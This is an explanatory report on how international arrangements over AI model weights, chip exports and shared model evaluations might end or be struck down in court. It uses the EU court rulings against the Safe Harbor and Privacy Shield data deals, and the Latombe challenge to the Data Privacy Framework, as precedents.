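# Can international agreements on AI model weights and computing power survive legal challenge?

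## What are these arrangements, and how can one come to an end?

International arrangements on advanced AI determine which countries may receive the most capable models, who may use the chips that run them, and how governments test them for dangers. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old. A handful of mainly American companies make the strongest models, so a country that builds neither models nor chips depends on decisions made elsewhere. European governments have been in a similar position with personal data, and the EU's highest court struck down two successive deals that allowed data transfers to the United States. Those cases are the closest thing to a test of how such arrangements fare in court.

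### Weights, compute and remote access

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the know-how behind them, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. An engineer can give some of that know-how away in a short conversation. Because weights are a single digital artifact, a company can secure them more easily and a lawmaker can name them in an export rule, but a thief can also steal all of them at once.

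Once model weights have been copied, nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer of a model with published weights can take down the download page, but people who have stored the file or posted it elsewhere still have it. The developer also cannot make them apply a fix, whereas the host of a closed model (one whose weights stay with the developer) can fix it for every user at once. Theft creates much the same problem, and the owner may not notice it because copying leaves the original in place. A court order is also of little use against a server that nobody can find.

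Guarding model weights against a determined state is hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping them in a few data centres, but warns that security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to build. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that is right, controlling a model's weights may preserve its lead over public models in hacking for less than a year.

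The file is also useless without hardware to run it. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, while others need specialised hardware. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Because chips are physical goods, customs officers can stop them at a border.

Remote access lets a customer in one country use model weights and hardware in another without either crossing the border. The customer sends requests over a network to a data centre and receives the output. The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave this as its reason for issuing a rule in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointed to data centres in third countries through which customers could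 use American chips that the United States would not ship to them. The weakness of remote access for the customer's country is that the provider can switch it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how a government order in June 2026 led the company to disable two models for all its customers on the day the order came.

### Three kinds of arrangement

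The first kind of arrangement is a control on exporting models and weights, and the best-documented example is American. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of goods that need an export licence (government permission to send them abroad). The rule sorted countries into tiers. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, the weights of models above a set compute threshold could not be exported to countries in the lowest tier, which included China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in top-tier countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The next administration declined to enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues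 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau formally deleted most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

The United States has changed its rules on access to compute even more, and the affected countries have had to adjust. The Diffusion Rule had also covered chips, and it gave a role to bilateral understandings between the United States and a buyer's government. In January 2026, when that rule was already no longer enforced, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the treatment of certain chips for China and Macau. Officials would now weigh each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. The bureau tightened its controls again in November. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule requires a licence for chips when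 the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined power. The same rule imposed new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-headquartered companies.

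Governments also make joint promises about the supply chain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes a November 2026 effort by nine governments to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China.

The third kind of arrangement is shared evaluation. Governments, or institutes that work for them, test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and share their methods and results with one another. For instance, the US government and the British institute both took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before Anthropic launched the model. The most ambitious text so far is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised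 to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository for them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, but the US government did not.

### A patchwork without a treaty

None of the recent surveys of the field identifies a binding treaty on securing model weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed the international instruments on AI in October 2026 and found that only one is binding. That instrument appears to be the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Its purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is different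 from controlling who holds model weights and chips.

Even that convention was not yet in force in October 2026. Wahl explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. That ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May, came from the European Union, which is not a member of the Council. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) accordingly classed the convention as non-binding as of March 2026. The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because the convention is binding in form but has no force until enough states ratify it.

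Many stronger arrangements have been proposed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several drafts, including one by the campaign group PauseAI for an international AI safety agency. It reports the view that a treaty between two states may be more feasible in the short run than one among many, but also cites others who think no treaty is feasible soon. The second view gets some support from the related field of AI-powered weapons, where UN talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

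What governments have in the meantime is a patchwork of five legal forms, not all of which AI arrangements use yet:

- A treaty is a binding agreement between states under international law. It is bilateral with two parties and multilateral with more.
- An executive agreement also binds the United States internationally, but the president makes it without asking the Senate to consent to a treaty.
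- A non-binding arrangement is a memorandum, declaration or joint statement that creates political commitments and no legal duties.
- An adequacy decision is a European Commission decision that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission adopts it alone, even after long negotiations with the other side.
- A national export rule is one country's own law on what may leave, for whom, and with what permission.

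A non-binding text can sound binding. The Paris Declaration uses "we commit" in several places, but it provides for no ratification or dispute procedure, and company chiefs signed it alongside heads of government, which would be unusual in a treaty between states. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that twenty-one Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance" in July 2026. That statement is also non-binding, so a government that ignored it would break a political promise but not the law.

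Legal form also determines whether there is anything for a court to review. A court can annul a Commission decision or block a Commerce Department rule because each is an official act under a legal system that the court enforces, but a joint statement contains no such act.

### Five ways to end

A court can annul the arrangement itself. Both early data deals ended this way, when the EU court found the Commission's decisions invalid. This requires someone with the right to sue, a legal act to challenge, and a conflict between that act and a higher rule.

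A court can also leave the arrangement alone and strike down the domestic law that implements it. Suppose the United States promised its allies to keep certain weights from hostile actors and used a licensing law to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If a court ruled that they did, and that the licensing law went too far, the promise would still stand, but the United States would have lost its means of keeping it.

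Governments can withdraw from these arrangements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the rules for treaties, which come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. A party may leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party needs that consent unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Withdrawal can be less orderly in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow gave up intermediate-range nuclear missiles for an unlimited time. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. A government can leave a non-binding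 arrangement more easily, by no longer taking part.

Domestic changes can also end an arrangement in practice while leaving its text in place. The AI Diffusion Rule shows how far this can go, although it was one country's rule and never an agreement. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was itself a "rule" in the legal sense. The question is reasonable, because anyone who wants to challenge this sort of change must first find something to challenge. The January 2026 change for China was subtler, because exporters still needed a licence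 and only their chances of getting one changed.

Finally, an arrangement can lapse because its term expires without renewal or because a newer one replaces it. Replacement can cause little disruption. For example, the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization replaced the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and carried over its rules.

### What happens the next day

The immediate effect depends on whether a prohibition or a permission has ended. When a court suspends a ban on exporting weights, a developer may send them abroad that same day, and those copies will remain abroad even if a higher court restores the ban a week later. The loss of a permission is easier to reverse. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the US government lifted its June order, Anthropic began to bring Fable 5 back gradually,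 but could at first release Mythos 5 only to American organisations, so foreign partners had to wait.

The change can be slower for hardware. The November 2026 rule gave data centres that already served the restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and it exempted some shipments already in transit for 30 days. The table uses American controls as its example and lists the most likely candidates to sue, though a court might not hear their cases.

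| Kind of arrangement | Usual legal form | Who could sue | In which court | The next day, if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on exporting models and weights | National export rule, or an order to a single company | The developer; perhaps someone who wants to publish weights and claims a right to free speech | US federal courts | Exports become lawful, and copies that leave stay out even if the control returns |
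| Access to compute | National export rules and licences, sometimes with an understanding between governments | Chip makers, cloud companies and data centre operators; foreign customers with more difficulty | US federal courts | If a permission goes, new chips stop arriving and rented access can end, while installed chips still run; if a restriction goes, sales can resume |
| Shared evaluations | Declarations, memoranda and voluntary cooperation by companies | Probably nobody | Probably none | Testers may lose early access to models and to each other's unpublished results; published findings remain |

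Governments that depend on American models and chips are not among the likely claimants. An export licence is between the Commerce Department and a company, and signatories cannot enforce a declaration, so a government that lost access would mostly have to negotiate. The data deals had far more possible claimants, because they included any European whose data crossed the Atlantic.

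## Why did Europe's highest court strike down two data transfer deals?

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down both data deals for much the same reason. American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data under rules that set too few limits, and Europeans who objected had no proper court to turn to. The European Commission had nevertheless declared the protection adequate. Both cases began with a complaint that the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximillian Schrems filed in 2013.

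### From a ban to a permission, and back

EU law bans companies from sending personal data out of the EU unless the data will remain protected. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 set this rule, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has kept it since May 2018. The Commission can lift the ban for a whole country by issuing an adequacy decision.

In the first case, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), known as Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how people can indirectly challenge a Commission adequacy decision. The decision binds every member state, so a national data protection regulator cannot stop the transfers just because it disagrees. It must still examine a complaint from anyone whose data has been or could be transferred abroad. The regulator can take the matter to a national court if it agrees with the complaint, and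 the complainant can do so if the regulator rejects it. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid, so national judges who also doubt the decision's validity must refer the question to it.

This kind of legal challenge is slow, but almost anyone can start one. A complainant does not have to prove that an intelligence agency looked at the data or that any harm followed.

Once a case arrives, the judges compare the Commission's decision with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Four of its articles mattered here:

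- Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications.
- Article 8 protects personal data.
- Article 47 gives everyone whose rights have been violated an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal.
- Article 52(1) allows limits on these rights only if a law provides for them, the core of the right survives, and the limits go no further than necessary. Lawyers call this last condition proportionality.

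### Safe Harbor and Schrems I

The first deal, Safe Harbor, rested on a European Commission decision of 26 July 2000. An American company could join by sending the US Commerce Department a letter that described its privacy policy and committed it to certain privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could act against companies that broke that commitment. By September 2013 the scheme had 3,246 members, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. But the requirements of American national security, law enforcement and the public interest took priority over the principles.

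In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data America's National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. On 25 June Schrems complained to the Irish data protection regulator, asking it to forbid Facebook's Irish subsidiary from transferring users' data to servers in the United States. He complained in Ireland because Europeans who joined Facebook signed a contract with that subsidiary.

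The regulator declined to investigate. It saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's data, and the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems asked the Irish High Court to review that refusal. The High Court accepted that the surveillance served necessary aims, but found "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. In July 2014 it referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, asking only whether the regulator had to accept the Commission's finding. The Court of Justice answered that the regulator had to examine the complaint with complete independence. It also ruled on Safe Harbor itself, which Schrems had never formally challenged.

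To reach its decision, the court had to define "adequate" protection, because the directive did not. It required protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. A foreign country may use different means, but they must work in practice. Without this test, companies could escape EU law by processing data elsewhere. The judges added that they would review adequacy decisions strictly and consider events since their adoption. The Commission must also keep checking whether its finding still holds. An adequacy decision can therefore become invalid because of changes in the foreign country, even if its text stays the same.

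Safe Harbor clearly failed this test. Its principles bound companies but not American public authorities. The Commission's decision contained no finding on whether American rules limited surveillance or whether people had legal protection against it. The Federal Trade Commission dealt only with commercial disputes, so it could not help someone with a complaint about the NSA.

The Commission had also supplied evidence against its own decision in two papers from November 2013, which the judges quoted at length. It reported that American agencies could process the transferred data beyond what national security strictly required, and that Europeans had no way to see, correct or erase it. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but warned that revoking it would hurt the member companies, and opened talks with Washington instead.

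In Schrems I, on 6 October 2015, the judges declared the Commission's whole decision invalid because the Commission had never stated that American law in fact ensured adequate protection. They did not examine the content of the privacy principles. They also struck down a clause that had restricted national regulators' power to suspend transfers, and they set no transition period. The judges did say that general access to the content of communications would compromise the essence of Article 7, and that a law offering people no legal remedy would do the same to Article 47. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, a law firm's summary of the history, describes both judgments as findings that American surveillance fell short of EU standards, which is a little too strong for Schrems I because its formal ground was narrower.

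This left the Commission free to try again with a fuller assessment of American law.

### How Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 work

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of American companies. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up certifications for a special surveillance court, which list the categories of foreign intelligence to be gathered but name no individuals. The court approves the programme as a whole but does not check whether each target is proper, so the agencies make that choice themselves.

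They then collect the data in two ways. Under a programme called PRISM, internet companies must hand over all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under Upstream, the telecoms companies that run the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter the traffic that passes through them. The Irish High Court found in 2017 that Upstream covered messages about a selector as well as those to or from it.

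American officials value this power highly. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. When the article appeared in June 2026, Congress was about to let Section 702 expire. Even after it expired, collection could continue until the surveillance court's yearly approval ran out, and companies would still have to comply.

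Executive Order 12333 is a presidential directive that organises American intelligence work. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) stresses in a white paper that the order gives no power to compel companies. The agencies collect the data themselves, for instance by tapping cables on the Atlantic seabed before the data reaches the United States. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, notes that no judge authorises this collection and that only the executive oversees it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, says that programmes under the order include bulk collection from cables carrying traffic out of the EU.

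A European company needs different precautions against cable tapping and Section 702. Strong encryption may protect data from tapping as it crosses the Atlantic. It does little against Section 702 if the American recipient holds the key, because the government can order the recipient to hand over the readable data.

After the Snowden revelations, President Obama further limited surveillance through Presidential Policy Directive 28 of January 2014. It required agencies to keep their work "as tailored as feasible", for foreigners as well as Americans. Agencies could still collect data in bulk when they had no identifier to narrow the search.

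### Privacy Shield and Schrems II

The Commission adopted the second deal, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. Companies still joined by certifying themselves, and the exception for national security remained. But American officials now supplied letters describing the limits on surveillance, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to take complaints from Europeans. The Commission also assessed American law at length and concluded that surveillance would stay within what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had effective legal protection. The court had struck down Safe Harbor because the Commission had made no such assessment.

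By then the next case had already begun. After Schrems I, the Irish High Court sent the original complaint back to the regulator, and Facebook Ireland explained that it had made a large part of its transfers under standard contractual clauses, a model contract approved by the Commission. Schrems rewrote his complaint in December 2015 to challenge those transfers too, arguing that American law obliged Facebook to make the data available to the NSA and the FBI whatever its contracts said. This time the regulator provisionally agreed with him. It could not strike down a Commission decision, so on 31 May 2016 it sued Facebook Ireland and Schrems in the High Court to have the question referred to the EU's Court of Justice. The High Court took evidence on American law, with the US government taking part, and referred eleven questions in May 2018.

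The regulator filed its lawsuit before Privacy Shield existed and challenged only the model contract. Facebook Ireland helped bring Privacy Shield into the case by arguing that the Commission's new finding bound the Irish regulator. If the finding was binding, the judges had to decide whether it was valid. On 16 July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the model contract and struck down Privacy Shield.

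The judges began with the rights to privacy and data protection in Articles 7 and 8. A law that interferes with these rights must itself set clear and precise limits on the interference. The judges found no such limits in Section 702, nor any guarantees for the foreigners it targets. The surveillance court did not make up for this, because it never reviewed individual targets. Obama's directive was not enough either, because the US government had accepted, in reply to a question from the judges, that Europeans could not enforce it in court. Executive Order 12333 also gave Europeans no enforceable rights, and it allowed bulk access to data in transit without any judicial review. The judges concluded that neither programme was limited to what was strictly necessary. The executive order is part of the formal finding against Privacy Shield, although the discussion of it is short and Nash writes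 that Schrems II mentioned it only in passing.

It is debatable whether the judges read Section 702 correctly. Raul (2021) argues in *Transferring EU Data To US After New Contractual Safeguards* that the statute does restrict whom the government may target. But the first restriction he lists protects people known to be in the United States, so it doesn't protect a Facebook user in Vienna. The ACLU disagrees with Raul and regards Upstream as indiscriminate. They differ partly over whether to count only the people targeted or everyone whose traffic is filtered. The agencies do pick targets under Section 702, but they have to filter a great deal of other people's traffic to find the targets' messages in the cables.

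The other half of the judgment concerned remedies. Europeans had difficulty using ordinary American courts. According to an expert report by the ACLU (2018), the government maintains that it generally need not tell people it has spied on them, claimants struggle to show that they have the right to sue, and officials can invoke state secrets. The Commission had admitted that the available remedies did not cover some surveillance, including surveillance under Executive Order 12333. The ombudsperson was meant to make up for these gaps.

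The job went to a senior State Department official, who would receive a European's complaint, consult the existing oversight bodies and confirm either that the agencies had followed the rules or that they had corrected any violation. The judges started from the premise that people must be able to bring legal action before an independent and impartial court. The ombudsperson fell short on two counts:

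- The office was not independent. The Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson and received the reports, and nothing in the Commission's decision protected the holder from dismissal.
- The ombudsperson could not give orders to the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation found, but this was a political commitment on which no individual could rely in court.

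*International Law Recent Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the lack of proportionality as the first ground for the ruling and says the missing remedies reinforced the result. If that reading is right, a better ombudsperson alone would not have saved the deal. In Schrems I, the court had faulted omissions in the Commission's decision, but in Schrems II it found fault with American law itself, which the Commission could not amend.

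Privacy Shield ended on the day of the judgment. The judges considered keeping it in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but decided that ending it immediately would not create one, because the GDPR still allows some transfers to countries without adequate protection. For example, data can be transferred when a person has explicitly consented or when a contract with that person requires it. These exceptions suit individual transactions, such as hotel bookings, better than the routine transfers involved in running a social network.

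### Fifteen years, then four

| Deal | Adopted | Struck down | Lifespan | Wait for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 | 15 years and 2 months | 9 months, until 12 July 2016 |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 | 4 years | Almost 3 years, until 10 July 2023 |

Privacy Shield offered more protection than Safe Harbor but lasted only four years, compared with fifteen, mostly because it was challenged sooner. Safe Harbor ran for almost thirteen years before Schrems complained, and then lasted another 27 months. The lawsuit that brought down Privacy Shield started six weeks before the Commission adopted the deal, so it lasted roughly as long as the courts needed to decide the case. Two cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that a deal of this kind lasts two to four years once a determined opponent is in court.

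The replacements also took different amounts of time. The United States and the EU had been discussing Safe Harbor's weaknesses since 2013, which probably helped them replace it with Privacy Shield within nine months. After Schrems II, the United States first had to change its surveillance rules, which it did by executive order in October 2022. The third deal, the Data Privacy Framework, followed nine months later.

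### What companies did in the gaps

Many companies fell back on standard contractual clauses, a text drafted by the Commission and signed by both the European company that sends the data and the foreign company that receives it. The recipient promises to handle the data as EU law requires and to warn the sender if its own country's law makes that impossible. The sender must then stop the transfers or end the contract, and the recipient must return or destroy the data it already has. The people the data describes can enforce many of these promises in court, although they did not sign the contract.

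A contract cannot bind the NSA, and the judges in Schrems II acknowledged this. They upheld the clauses because, unlike an adequacy decision, they contain no finding about any particular country, and because they require companies to stop sending data when the clauses cannot be honored. But companies now had to check, before sending any data, whether the destination's law allowed the recipient to comply, and add their own safeguards if it did not. If no safeguard was enough, they had to stop the transfer, and the regulator had to intervene if they did not.

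This was a problem for companies like Facebook, because the judges had just found that Section 702 failed EU standards, and Section 702 applied to Facebook's American parent whichever legal basis Facebook Ireland chose for the transfers. The clauses were a sounder option for companies whose data intelligence agencies would not want. The Commerce Department emphasized this in a September 2020 white paper, arguing that the judges' concerns were unlikely to arise for many companies.

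After Schrems I, regulators gave businesses a transition period by jointly holding off enforcement until the end of January 2016. Computer Weekly's *Schrems v Facebook* quotes a lawyer who expected businesses to ask for a similar transition after the second judgment in July 2020, but this time the regulators offered none. Facebook kept sending the data. On the day of the second judgment, it told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that it was considering the implications and looked forward to regulatory guidance.

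In May 2023, almost three years after Schrems II, the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer Europeans' data to the United States under the clauses. It also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within about five months. The fine was the largest under the GDPR up to that time. The Irish regulator had not proposed any fine, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, overruled it. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework in July, before the deadline for suspending the transfers. Meta therefore never had to stop them, even though Schrems had won twice in the EU's highest court in the ten years since his complaint.

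So the judgments changed the legal basis for data transfers more than they reduced the transfers themselves. Companies paid for legal assessments and, in Meta's case, a very large fine, but most could keep operating because a second legal route was still available. Lawyers still plan for another such ruling, and WilmerHale advises clients who use the third deal to keep standard contractual clauses ready.

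### Did the judges hold the United States to a standard that European states escape?

Some EU countries' intelligence agencies also intercept communications on a large scale. In Schrems II, the Irish High Court asked whether American law should be compared with EU law or with the national laws of the member states, and whether their national security practices should count. The Court of Justice chose EU law, read in the light of the Charter. It also rejected an argument based on the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The judges said that rule applies only to member states. The United States therefore had to meet a standard that EU law may not impose on France, because French agencies can invoke a national security exemption that the NSA cannot.

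The usual reply is that European agencies do answer to judges. Less than three months after Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) ruled on a British scheme under which telecoms companies passed traffic and location data to the security agencies in bulk. EU law still applied to Britain during its transition out of the Union. The court held that governments must comply with EU law when they order companies to hand over data, even for national security, and that EU law forbids such general and indiscriminate transfers. European states also answer to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which belongs to the Council of Europe. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), that court found that Britain's bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy.

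This answers the charge for Section 702 but not for Executive Order 12333. The Court of Justice would apply the same Charter to a European law that compelled companies to hand over data, as Section 702 does. But when a European agency taps a cable without involving any company, the Court leaves the matter to national constitutions and the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts bulk interception in principle if there are safeguards at every stage. The United States therefore faces a stricter test on cable tapping than EU members do. This argument could not have saved Privacy Shield, because an adequacy decision depends on how well the foreign country protects the data, regardless of how well EU members protect it.

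## Is the third data transfer deal holding?

The third deal, the Data Privacy Framework, is still in force. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, one level below the Court of Justice, rejected the first legal challenge to it. But the General Court considered American law only as it stood in July 2023, and several of the safeguards it relied on have weakened since. An appeal is pending, and Schrems is preparing a new case of his own.

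### What the deal added

For companies, the new deal works much like Privacy Shield. They still certify themselves, and the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission still hold them to their promises. *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), by Schrems's campaign group noyb, describes the deal as almost identical in structure to the two that the judges struck down.

The new part is a government measure, Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022. It responds to the two objections in Schrems II, that American surveillance lacked clear limits and that Europeans had no proper court to turn to.

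The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, the same conditions the EU's Charter sets for restricting a right. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, agencies may collect data in bulk only for a validated intelligence priority that they cannot reasonably pursue through targeted collection. The order also lists the objectives that can justify bulk collection, but the president may update the list in secret.

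Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025) describes the two-stage complaints procedure that the order created. A European's complaint first goes to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence. The complainant can then ask a new body, the Data Protection Review Court, to review the officer's decision. The court's rulings bind the intelligence agencies, unlike the old ombudsperson's findings. The Attorney General appoints the court's judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog for government surveillance, and may dismiss them only for good cause. The board also monitors how the agencies apply the order and whether complaints get a prompt answer.

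Despite its name, the review court is part of the Justice Department. It exists under the executive order and a regulation by the Attorney General, not a law passed by Congress, so a president could redesign or abolish it without a vote. Nash points out that President Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term, though he left the one behind the court in place.

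The European Data Protection Board welcomed the new arrangement's substantial improvements on the earlier deals, as Clifford Chance report, but wanted to keep monitoring bulk collection, the retention and sharing of data, and the openness of the complaints procedure.

### A faster route to court

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued the Commission on 6 September 2023, less than two months after it adopted the deal. He also sits on the board of the French data protection regulator, but he sued as a private user of online services that send his data to the United States.

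Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul the Commission's decision, whereas Schrems had gone through a national regulator and national courts. The direct route was quicker, but it still took two years, and the General Court's president refused to suspend the deal in the meantime because he saw no urgency. Latombe also had to show that the decision directly affected him before he could sue, as Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*.

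The judges never said whether he had shown it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), they went straight to the merits because they thought this served the sound administration of justice. A court can do this when the claimant would lose anyway, but the question remains open on appeal.

### Why Latombe lost

Latombe's main target was the review court. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists his three reasons for doubting its independence:

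- It reviews the decisions of an officer who reports to the Director of National Intelligence.
- The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting an oversight board that is itself part of the executive.
- An executive act created it, so it is not a tribunal "established by law", as Article 47 of the Charter requires.

The General Court rejected all three on 3 September 2025. According to Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, it reasoned that the review court is institutionally separate from the officer whose decisions it checks, and that the oversight board is formally part of the executive but works independently of it. Nash adds that the General Court cited the board's bipartisan membership and the rule that its members cannot hold another government post. The review court's judges are also protected against dismissal much as American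 federal judges are, and neither the Attorney General nor the agencies may interfere with their work.

On "established by law", the judges assessed whether the founding text contained enough guarantees of independence, rather than what form it took. They had some support in Schrems II, where the Court of Justice had accepted that a body outside the judiciary could provide the remedy if it offered guarantees equivalent to those of Article 47. They added that the Commission must monitor American law continuously and can suspend the deal if the guarantees disappear.

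Pingen and Wahl report that critics found this too trusting. The critics objected that the Court of Justice has been much stricter about judicial independence in Poland, and that a president who can revoke the order at will may not respect the protection against dismissal either. The comparison with Poland is fair, because a rule against dismissing judges gives them little protection if the government it binds can revoke it.

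American agencies can collect data in bulk on its way from Europe without prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. Latombe also argued that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The General Court replied that Schrems II requires only judicial review after the fact, which the review court now provides. It also found that American law does not permit indiscriminate bulk collection, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contained Section 702, authorises only targeted collection.

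Latombe cited two Court of Justice rulings in cases brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch*, a British case. The General Court thought the La Quadrature du Net rulings irrelevant and the context of *Big Brother Watch* different. Nash considers its reading of both quite narrow and thinks the Court of Justice might not share it. *Big Brother Watch* is probably the more awkward precedent for the Commission, because the European Court of Human Rights said that the safeguards bulk interception needs include independent authorisation at the outset.

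Latombe also objected to the president's power to update the objectives of bulk collection in secret, again without success.

Latombe's remaining arguments concerned automated decisions and data security rather than spying. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone, and American law has no general rule of this kind. The judges answered that the GDPR often still applies to the companies that handle transferred data, and that specific American laws offer protection in areas such as credit, housing, employment and insurance. They accepted that some cases fall outside both sets of rules, but thought them too few to make the system inadequate. They rejected his complaint about data security because the deal's requirements were similar to the GDPR's, though worded differently.

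Nash calls the lawsuit narrow and rushed, and suggests that the court may have upheld the deal more because Latombe's arguments were weak than because the deal is strong.

### Judging the law of July 2023

The General Court assessed American law as it stood on 10 July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. The court's press release, republished by the Maltese data protection regulator as *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (IDPC, 2025), states that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption of the contested decision". Biden was president then, and the three Democrats on the oversight board still had their seats. By the time of the judgment, Biden had left office and the three Democrats no longer had their seats.

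Allioui sees this as a departure from earlier rulings, in which the Court of Justice took account of the current situation. Nash attributes the difference to the type of lawsuit. In an action for annulment, judges ask whether the Commission acted lawfully when it took its decision, so they disregard later events. Schrems I, where later events did count, was referred by a national court. Nash's explanation is more convincing because it makes the two approaches compatible. It also means the General Court did not approve the deal as it now stands.

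Allioui also suspects that the judgment's phrase "substantially equivalent" reflects a lower standard. The wording probably comes from translation. A reader's comment under the article points out that the French text of Schrems I used the same expression, while the English text of the new judgment still uses "essential equivalence".

### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) names the Commission, Ireland and the United States as the other parties and gives four grounds:

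- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not guarantee its independence, and the General Court misjudged the evidence on this point.
- The formal nature of the text that created the review court does matter, so a body without a basis in law cannot satisfy Article 47.
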